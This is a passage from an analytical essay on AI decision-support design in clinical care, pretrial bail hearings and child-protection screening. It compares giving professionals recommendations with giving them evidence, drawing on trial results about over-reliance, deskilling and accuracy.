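An AI can have high average accuracy and still do badly for one group of patients. Suppose a tool is right 90% of the time overall, but only 50% of the time for the one patient in ten whose skin looks unlike most of its training images. It is then right about 94% of the time for everyone else. By the house-price rates, recommendations are better for most patients, but giving the unusual patients' doctors evidence instead would prevent about seven errors per 1,000 patients.

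To do that, someone has to recognise the unusual patients. A model can give a wrong answer with high confidence in these cases, so a doctor may be the first to notice that something is wrong. The tool's evidence helps her do this, for instance when its main reason for suggesting melanoma is a dark patch that she can see is a tattoo.

She may also know facts that the tool wasn't given, and Guo and colleagues allow for this when they calculate the best result anyone could achieve with a tool. Suppose a patient mentions on her way out that she scraped the mark on a fence last week. A doctor who sees only "melanoma, 80%" can't tell whether that figure accounts for the scrape. With a list of evidence, she can see that the bleeding counted towards melanoma and that the list doesn't include an injury.

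Both arguments are good reasons to show evidence but weaker reasons to hide the answer, since the doctor could still spot the tattoo or remember the fence with "melanoma" at the top of the screen. She might be less inclined to look for them, and the radiologists' results suggest that this is a serious worry. But it must be weighed against the 93 cases in which participants failed to use a right answer they could see.

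A stronger reason to withhold a recommendation is that the right choice may depend on the person's values. A diagnosis is right or wrong, so an AI can be more accurate than a doctor at making one. But the choice between surgery and waiting may depend on how much a patient fears a scar or a recurrence, and no record of past cases contains the right answer for her. Recommending surgery assumes a view of that trade-off, perhaps one that nobody chose. It makes sense for the tool to give the diagnosis and its probability, then show the reasons for and against each treatment without choosing one.

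People affected by a decision also need something they can dispute. A patient shown the evidence can say that the mark never bled, but a score alone gives her little to dispute. A recommendation with the evidence attached would meet this need, as it would the accountable doctor's need for reasons.

### Losing the skill

If doctors usually accept an AI's answer, they may forget how to reach their own. They would then be less able to manage when the tool is unavailable, and less able to catch its mistakes.

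The most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, where AI can mark suspected growths on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) compared examinations performed without AI at four Polish centres before and after they introduced such a system. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of these examinations before and 22.4% after.

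A six-point drop in the detection rate in a few months is worrying, particularly among experienced doctors. But the study was observational. Doctors may have used AI for only some kinds of patient, or been busier in the later period, and either could lower the rate without any loss of skill.

Even if the drop is real, the AI may still be worth using. Suppose a system raises detection by five points when it is running and lowers it by six when it isn't. Patients as a group gain if it runs for more than about 55% of examinations. That calculation leaves out the doctor's declining ability to notice what the system misses, which wouldn't show in the figures until the system failed.

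The study also doesn't show that evaluative AI would protect skill, because the centres didn't try it. The best evidence on that comes from Gajos and Mamykina (2022), who ran three experiments in which people made decisions about nutrition with a simulated AI. People who saw a recommendation and an explanation before choosing made better decisions but learned nothing measurable about nutrition. The same was true of people who chose first and saw the recommendation afterwards. Only people who saw an explanation without a recommendation both made better decisions and learned more about nutrition.

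This supports Miller more than any of the accuracy results do. People seem to learn when they have to work out the answer, and a recommendation lets them skip that step. But learning a few facts about food in one session is very different from maintaining a clinical skill for years. Learning also depends on people using the explanation, and the explanation-only group in the house-price experiment mostly didn't.

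A hospital could protect doctors' skill with less risk to patients by withholding the AI's answers only in a set of practice cases, rather than in every case. Doctors might diagnose one lesion in ten with the AI's evidence alone, or with no AI, and see the tool's answer and the laboratory result later. Old cases with known outcomes would be preferable, because a doctor's mistakes in practice would not harm current patients.

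### Answering first

Several designs try to keep the benefits of both formats. In the simplest, a form of cognitive forcing, the doctor commits to her own answer before she sees the AI's. This makes her think first and leaves a record of what she would have decided alone.

Answering before seeing the AI's answer also gives a person an answer to defend. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, asked 27 people to solve visual pattern puzzles. They were right 37% of the time alone, 50% after seeing the AI's answer and 49% after also seeing an explanation, although the explanation made them more confident. The researchers had told them that the AI was right about 76% of the time. For each extra point of confidence in their first answer, on a five-point scale, people's odds of switching to a conflicting AI answer fell by about 42%.

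In the trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians did about equally well overall whether they answered before or after seeing the AI's assessment. But those who saw the assessment first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. Answering first doesn't seem to reduce accuracy much, but nothing in the trial suggests that it improves accuracy.

The answer-first version also affected the AI, which was supposed to assess each case independently but received the physician's diagnoses along with the case. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI went first. The AI's second opinion is less useful when it has already seen the physician's. Developers can prevent this by having the model assess the case before it receives the physician's answer.

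People may also try less hard at the first step if they know help is coming. In the nephrology trial, the AI group was right 25% of the time before seeing GPT-5's suggestion, compared with 37% for the group without AI. Chance could explain the difference, and Bentegeac and colleagues don't attribute it to effort. But a hospital that wants honest first answers should check that doctors aren't typing the first diagnosis that comes to mind.

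### Speaking up only on disagreement

Miller proposes a tool that intervenes only when it disagrees with the person's choice. This would save time when the two agree and give the doctor a reason to look again when they don't. The tool in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* similarly runs in the background and interrupts only when it detects a possible error. Its results with real patients are probably the best evidence for this design, though the study compared it with no AI, not with an AI that gives evidence or a plain recommendation.

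How much the tool helps depends on how the doctor responds to its objections. Suppose she is right about 80% of yes-or-no questions, the AI is right about 90%, and their errors are independent. They disagree on 26 questions in every 100, and the AI is right about 18 of those and the doctor about eight. If she accepts 48% of the AI's correct objections (the rate at which the nephrology participants corrected their errors) and never gives up a right answer, her accuracy rises from 80% to about 89%, slightly below the 90% she would reach by always accepting the AI's answer.

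To beat the AI, the doctor has to tell the 18 cases from the eight, and evidence could be most useful here. She has formed a view, knows that a usually accurate tool disagrees, and has only 26 cases to study instead of 100. Two columns showing the evidence for her diagnosis and for the tool's would address the choice she faces. In another experiment by Cohen and colleagues, people answering questions from the US law school admission test were right 73% of the time when they saw an AI's answer and its written reasoning, compared with 49% when they saw only its answer. The AI alone was right 60% of the time, so people who saw its reasoning did better than the AI did. However, each group had only 20 people, and a logic puzzle contains everything a person needs to check the reasoning, which a patient's record rarely does.

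A tool that alerts doctors only when it disagrees with them can also do harm, because a doctor may take the lack of an alert as confirmation. In the consultation experiment, doctors who couldn't see the AI's suggestions made the same mistake as the AI in 39% of the cases where its leading suggestion was wrong. The tool would have given no alert in those cases. The patients would have been no worse off than without AI, unless the doctor took the lack of an alert as a reason to stop looking.

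### Letting the AI decide, with a way to object

The last compromise gives the decision to the AI in some or all cases. For another set of pattern puzzles, Cohen and colleagues calculated how many answers would have been correct if software had accepted the AI's answer whenever it was much more probable than the runner-up, and kept the person's answer otherwise. This policy would have got 69.5% right, compared with 60.5% for people who saw the AI's probabilities and made every decision themselves. The calculation used answers already collected from 20 people, so the gain may be smaller on new puzzles.

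This would leave people with only the cases in which the AI is unsure, where withholding its answer does the least harm. With fewer decisions to make, they would have more time to study the evidence for each. But nobody would review the cases in which the AI is confident and wrong.

An appeal is supposed to catch those errors. The AI decides, and a person reviews the case if someone objects. For a refund or a parking permit, this may well be best, since the applicant knows at once that something has gone wrong and loses little by waiting. EU law restricts this arrangement for decisions with serious effects, and there are also practical reasons to be wary of it.

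Suppose an insurer's AI decides 10,000 claims and gets 90% of them right. Suppose also that half of its 1,000 errors are wrongful refusals, and that 5% of the people wrongly refused appeal, which is the rate Cigna expected for its denials. A perfect reviewer would then correct only 25 errors. Nobody appeals a payment they shouldn't have received. A patient whose melanoma the AI misclassified as a mole won't appeal either, because she doesn't know about the error.

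The insurer could also have the reviewers check a random sample of decisions, which would catch errors that nobody complains about and show how accurate the AI is. Evaluative AI would suit the reviewers well because they would have few cases, time to read them and a duty to give reasons. It should use a different model from the one that made the decision, since the same model may repeat its mistake in the evidence it presents for and against.

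## Courts and child protection, where only some conditions hold

Courts and child protection agencies must deal with every arrest and every report of abuse that comes in, so they have less freedom than an insurer to give staff few cases and plenty of time. Their decisions are serious but frequent and usually quick, so only some of Miller's conditions hold. Researchers have run randomised trials in both fields with professionals deciding real cases, which is rare in research on decision support.

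### Rating the two decisions

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides at a first hearing whether to release the person until the case is over. In Dane County, Wisconsin, the main choice is between a signature bond, which is a signed promise to return to court, and cash bail, which the person must deposit with the court before release. Someone who can't pay stays in jail without having been convicted. People who are released may fail to return to court or may commit another crime, occasionally a violent one.

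*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) covers 1,891 first hearings in the county over 12 months, or about 36 a week. It includes only one hearing per person, so the full caseload was higher.

When someone reports that a child may be suffering abuse or neglect, child protection staff first decide whether to send an investigator. US hotlines receive over four million such calls a year, according to *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021), and the one in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, receives 15,000. If staff wrongly dismiss a report, the child may die. A needless investigation can be intrusive and traumatic for the family, and agencies don't have enough staff to investigate every report.

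Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, studied a large Colorado county where teams of about five social workers make this decision. Three or four teams meet each weekday morning, and each discusses a report until everyone agrees. The county received 8,309 reports in 17 months, or about 23 per weekday, which would give each team six to eight. Discussions averaged about 20 minutes. In a slightly different set of reports, only about a quarter of discussions lasted 15 minutes or more, so most were probably much shorter than the average.

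| Miller's condition | Judge at a first hearing | Team discussing a report |
|---|---|---|
| Medium or high stakes | Met: jail without a conviction, or a crime after release | Met: continued abuse, or a needless investigation |
| Accountable decision maker | Met: one judge with clear legal authority | Partly met: the team shares the decision and records its reasoning |
| Low frequency | Not met: at least 36 hearings a week | Not met: about 23 reports each weekday across three or four teams |
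| Time to explore | Probably not met: the person may be in jail until the judge decides | Partly met: minutes for most reports, longer for some |

The time rating for judges is the least certain, because figures for the length of these hearings are scarce. Accountability is weaker in child protection because no single member of the team has to defend its decision, and because a family that the team leaves alone often never learns that anyone reported it, so nobody asks why the team did nothing.

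### The judge and the printout

The Public Safety Assessment is a set of risk scores for first hearings. It rates from 1 to 6 the risk that a person will miss a court date and the risk that they will commit a new crime, and it flags some people as at risk of committing a violent crime. The scores use age and criminal history but not race or gender. A second formula combines the scores with other considerations, such as how much risk the county will tolerate, and recommends a signature bond or cash bail.

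In the Dane County trial, court staff calculated the scores for every case but gave the judge a printout only if the case number ended in an even digit. A clerk assigned the numbers in order, so in effect chance decided which cases had a printout. The printout contained the scores, the recommendation and the facts behind them, which makes it recommendation-driven support. In every case the judge also had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest. Defence lawyers sometimes added details about the person's job, family and time in the area.

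*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) uses a slightly updated version of the data analysed by Imai and colleagues. The data cover about 40% of the trial's cases, so the results are interim. Grimon and Mills also point out that the trial evaluated only one judge.

The printout barely changed how often the judge chose each option. The judge granted a signature bond in 75% of cases without it and 74% with it. But some individual decisions changed, since the judge's decision matched the recommendation in 70% of cases without the printout and 76% with it. When the formula recommended cash bail, the judge imposed it 43% of the time without the printout and 52% with it. When the formula recommended a signature bond, the judge granted one 85% of the time without the printout and 89% with it.

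It is hard to tell whether those changes were improvements, because nobody knows how a person held on cash bail would have behaved with a signature bond. Ben-Michael and colleagues solve part of this problem by using the random assignment, which should give the two groups about the same share of people who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond. If the judge gives signature bonds to more of those people in one group, fewer people in that group must have received unnecessary cash bail.

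The counts for new crimes in Imai and colleagues' data show how this works.

| Share of all cases | Without printout | With printout |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, no new crime | 52.4% | 53.1% |
| Signature bond, new crime | 22.4% | 21.3% |

The first row implies that unnecessary cash bail fell by about 0.7 points, and the second shows that signature bonds followed by a new crime fell by about 1.1 points. The judge's errors fell by slightly less than two points in total, but with fewer than 1,000 cases in each group, the margin of error on these raw counts is about seven points either way. In their fuller analysis, Ben-Michael and colleagues also found no significant change in errors for missed court dates, new crimes or violent crimes. The printout may still have done some good or harm too small to detect in the interim data.

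They also estimated that the formula, if it had made every decision, would have imposed more unnecessary cash bail than the judge did, with no significant reduction in missed risks. For violent crime, its total error rate was significantly higher than the judge's.

That comparison counts both errors as equally bad. For violent crime, the data favour the judge over the formula only if one unnecessary cash bail is at least 0.35 times as bad as one missed violent crime. Many people would say a violent crime is worse than three unnecessary bail orders, and for them the result is undecided. For missed court dates, the threshold is 1.63. The data did not favour the formula at any ratio Ben-Michael and colleagues tried, from 0.01 to 100.

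Llama 3, an openly available language model from 2024, was also harsher than the judge. It is much weaker than current models, and it received only the facts behind the scores, without the police account or anything the lawyers said.

Ben-Michael and colleagues then looked for the cases in which the judge should see the printout. With new crimes as the outcome, the best rule they found was to provide it only when all three risk scores were high. Even this rule prevented only about one error in every 100 cases compared with never providing the printout.

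### Why judges depart from scores

A judge who rejects a recommendation may disagree with the prediction or may be pursuing a different goal. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, studied the use of risk scores in sentencing. Judges changed their sentences in response to the scores, but they systematically departed from the recommendations in ways that suggested they had other goals. The scores did not detectably improve public safety or reduce incarceration.

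The 2019 version of *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* gives an example of those goals. Judges regularly showed leniency to young defendants despite their high risk of reoffending. That would be a mistake if sentences were meant only to prevent crime, but a judge may reasonably think that a 19-year-old deserves less blame than a 40-year-old. Judges also seemed to use the scores less over time, perhaps because they grew tired of them or decided that they weren't very informative.

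*Judging Risk*, a study of judges in Virginia, points out that judges can do this because states have made such scores advisory. A more recent review, Dyevre's *Man and Machine* (2026), also concludes that AI aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

### A score that leaves out the new report

The Colorado tool gives each child a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that the agency will place the child in foster care within two years. A score of 1 means a chance below 0.5%, a score of 15 means 14%, and a score of 20 means 48%. The model uses several hundred facts, mostly about the family's earlier contact with child protection. It doesn't use the new report, and it gives no reasons for a score.

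A team hears the full report, looks up the scores, and then discusses what to do. The tool doesn't recommend an investigation, and staff training included examples of why staff shouldn't decide on the score alone. A child with no history but a clear allegation of sexual abuse might score low, yet state law requires an investigation. A child with a long history will usually score high, but the agency shouldn't investigate if the new allegation doesn't amount to abuse or neglect.

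The trial, which began in November 2020, randomized which families' scores the teams could see. Grimon and Mills followed 4,681 children through hospital records. Their measure of harm combined six kinds of visit that can indicate maltreatment, including visits for injuries and exposure to drugs. Harm was 0.05 standard deviations lower among children whose scores were available (p = 0.046). Hospital visits for injuries fell by 21%, although that result was just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.068).

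The result is encouraging but not overwhelming. Grimon and Mills chose the six kinds of visit in advance, but not how to combine them. Visits of all six kinds fell, though no single decline was statistically significant. The largest effect was among the worst-off children. The share of children in the worst 1% for harm fell from about 1.5% to 0.6%, but this comparison wasn't in the original plan either.

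Teams got these results while investigating about 30% of reports, the same share as without the scores. They chose different reports, but did not investigate more of the children with high scores. Among children they decided not to investigate, later harm was lower when teams had the scores (p < 0.1), which suggests that they had become better at recognising who was safe.

Grimon and Mills think the score saved teams from piecing together a family's history and let them concentrate on what had changed. Discussion notes give this some support. With the scores available, teams were about four percentage points more likely to use words about time, such as "new" or "prior", and to mention siblings or custody. The change was small. A model given the notes could predict whether a team had seen a score only slightly better than chance.

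An algorithm that investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores would probably not have done better than the teams that saw the scores. Grimon and Mills estimated its results using assumptions that favoured it, such as that no child would have suffered if the algorithm had cancelled an investigation. Under realistic assumptions about how much investigations help, the teams with scores still did slightly better, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The algorithm alone would also have investigated more Hispanic and low-income children than the teams did without it.

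The tool has since spread to other agencies. But Oregon dropped an AI tool for child abuse cases in 2022, and Grimon and Mills note that concerns about bias have made some states hold back.

### When the score was wrong

A software fault in Allegheny County created an unplanned test of whether staff follow wrong scores. The county's tool also gives a score from 1 to 20, but it comes closer to a recommendation because it labels a case a "mandatory" investigation when the predicted risk of foster care is high enough. The call worker then needs a supervisor's approval to close the case without an investigation.

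After the tool's launch in August 2016, some of its database searches wrongly returned zeros, so it displayed some incorrect scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the displayed scores with the correct ones. Call workers investigated 66% of cases labelled mandatory, but only 57% of those that should not have had the label. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher and about 30% of the rest. They were less consistent when the displayed score was too high, except at the top of the scale.

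These figures don't prove that anyone noticed the fault, because a worker who judged each call and the family's records for herself would produce much the same pattern. But workers hadn't ignored the tool. After its launch, they investigated 71% of the cases whose correct score qualified for the mandatory label, up from 58%.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons why the errors did so little damage. Workers could still open the original records, which contained the correct history. They also had experience deciding without a score, which staff who join later won't have.

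The screen gave no explanation of the score. If it had listed the facts behind each score, workers might have spotted the false zeros, or they might have trusted the list and stopped opening the records. Evaluative AI would carry the same risk. It could have listed the false zeros as "no earlier reports" in the column against an investigation, making a software fault look like a finding about the family.

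### What the trials can show about the conditions

Neither trial included a group that saw evidence for and against each option, so they can't show whether evidence would work better than a score. They also didn't vary the stakes, accountability, caseload or time. Comparing Colorado with Dane County doesn't make up for this, because the Colorado tool helped teams, the Dane County tool informed a single judge, and the researchers measured success differently.

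The Colorado result shows that a tool can help people who decide often, so high frequency does not rule out decision support in general. The score took little time to read, and discussions were about as long with it as without it.

The results on time fit Miller's condition better. With the score, harm was about 0.11 standard deviations lower in discussions of at least 15 minutes, but only 0.01 lower in shorter ones. However, teams presumably talked longer about harder cases, so the score may have helped because those cases were hard rather than because the teams had more time.

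Neither the judge nor the social workers followed the machine blindly. Even when given the printout, the judge rejected almost half of the recommendations for cash bail. This supports Miller's suspicion that professionals making serious decisions behave differently from online volunteers. It also weakens one of his reasons for withholding recommendations, because over-reliance seems to be a smaller problem among these professionals than in most of the online experiments.

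The Colorado tool is in one respect closer to Miller's idea than the Dane County printout is. Its score leaves out the new report, so a team can't easily mistake it for the answer. The score is evidence about the family's past, which the team must combine with what the caller said. Grimon and Mills suggest that people and an algorithm may work well together only if some information is kept for people alone. If they are right, a tool could protect people's judgement by covering less of the case, without setting out two columns of evidence.

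### An evidence tool for the judge

Evaluative AI for first hearings would have to cover every option the judge has, including release with conditions such as monitoring. It should also keep the three risks separate, because someone who often misses court but has never hurt anyone may need a reminder more than detention.

The tool would need facts that favour release. The Public Safety Assessment uses only age and criminal history, while the judge hears about a steady job or ten years in the same town only if a lawyer mentions them. A tool built on court records alone could give the judge many reasons for cash bail and few against it, just because courts keep better records of crimes than of jobs.

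The weights would also be hard to estimate. To learn how strongly a fact predicts a new crime, developers need records of how people to whom it applies behaved after release. They have the fewest such records for the kinds of people judges usually detain, so the evidence for the weights would be weakest in those cases.

In sentencing, the tool would have to separate predictions from values. Youth is evidence that a person will reoffend, but listing it in a column headed "for prison" would turn a prediction into a view about punishment. The column should be headed "for reoffending", and the judge should decide how that affects the sentence.

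The tool is more likely to fail for lack of time than because of any other unmet condition. If a judge takes one minute to read the evidence and the lawyers take two more to respond, 36 hearings a week would take about an hour and 50 minutes longer. A court could probably find that time, but finding time to check the evidence would be harder. If the screen lists "no job" and the defence lawyer says that her client started work last week, someone has to call the employer while the client waits in jail.

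The comparison between the judge and the formula supports giving the judge evidence instead of a recommendation, because if the judge decides at least as well as the formula, hiding the formula's recommendation does little harm.

### An evidence tool for child protection

A child protection tool could show the Colorado score as one finding among several. Suppose one in ten children with a score goes into foster care within two years. A score of 20 multiplies the odds by about eight, from 0.11 to 0.92, which makes it "substantial" evidence that the child will go into foster care. A score of 15 multiplies the odds by only about one and a half, which is "not significant", but a team that sees only the score could easily take it too seriously because 15 looks high on a scale of 20.

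Evidence that a child is in danger also doesn't fully show that an investigation would help. In the trial, 30% of the children with the highest score had already had an investigation in the previous year, and another might have found nothing new. The tool would therefore have to show what had changed since the last visit. It should also link every finding to the original record so that staff could catch a fault like the one in Allegheny County.

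AI that weighs evidence instead of recommending would suit the child protection agency in Colorado, which by law must have evidence other than the algorithm's output before it investigates an allegation. The team can't give a high score as its reason for investigating, but it might cite a finding in the family's records as part of its reason.

If reading the evidence added three minutes per person to each report, teams of five handling a total of 23 reports a day would need almost six more hours of staff time every weekday. The tool would recover some of that time if it replaced the searches that team members now do by hand. The agency could also use it only for difficult reports. If those were a quarter of the total, the added time would fall to about an hour and a half a day.

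Frequency is a bigger problem than time here because the same families are often reported again. Children in the trial appeared in an average of 2.2 reports, and about 70% had a family history with the agency. A team would therefore see much of the same evidence repeatedly, and in the study of reminders to doctors, the doctors accepted fewer reminders when more of them were repeats. A new adult in the home could be the one fact that matters but be listed below twenty findings the team had read a month earlier.

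Putting new findings first would be an incomplete remedy, because many of them will be in the caller's account. In Colorado, the text of that account never reached the state computers that calculated the scores, so the team would still have to find the most important evidence itself.
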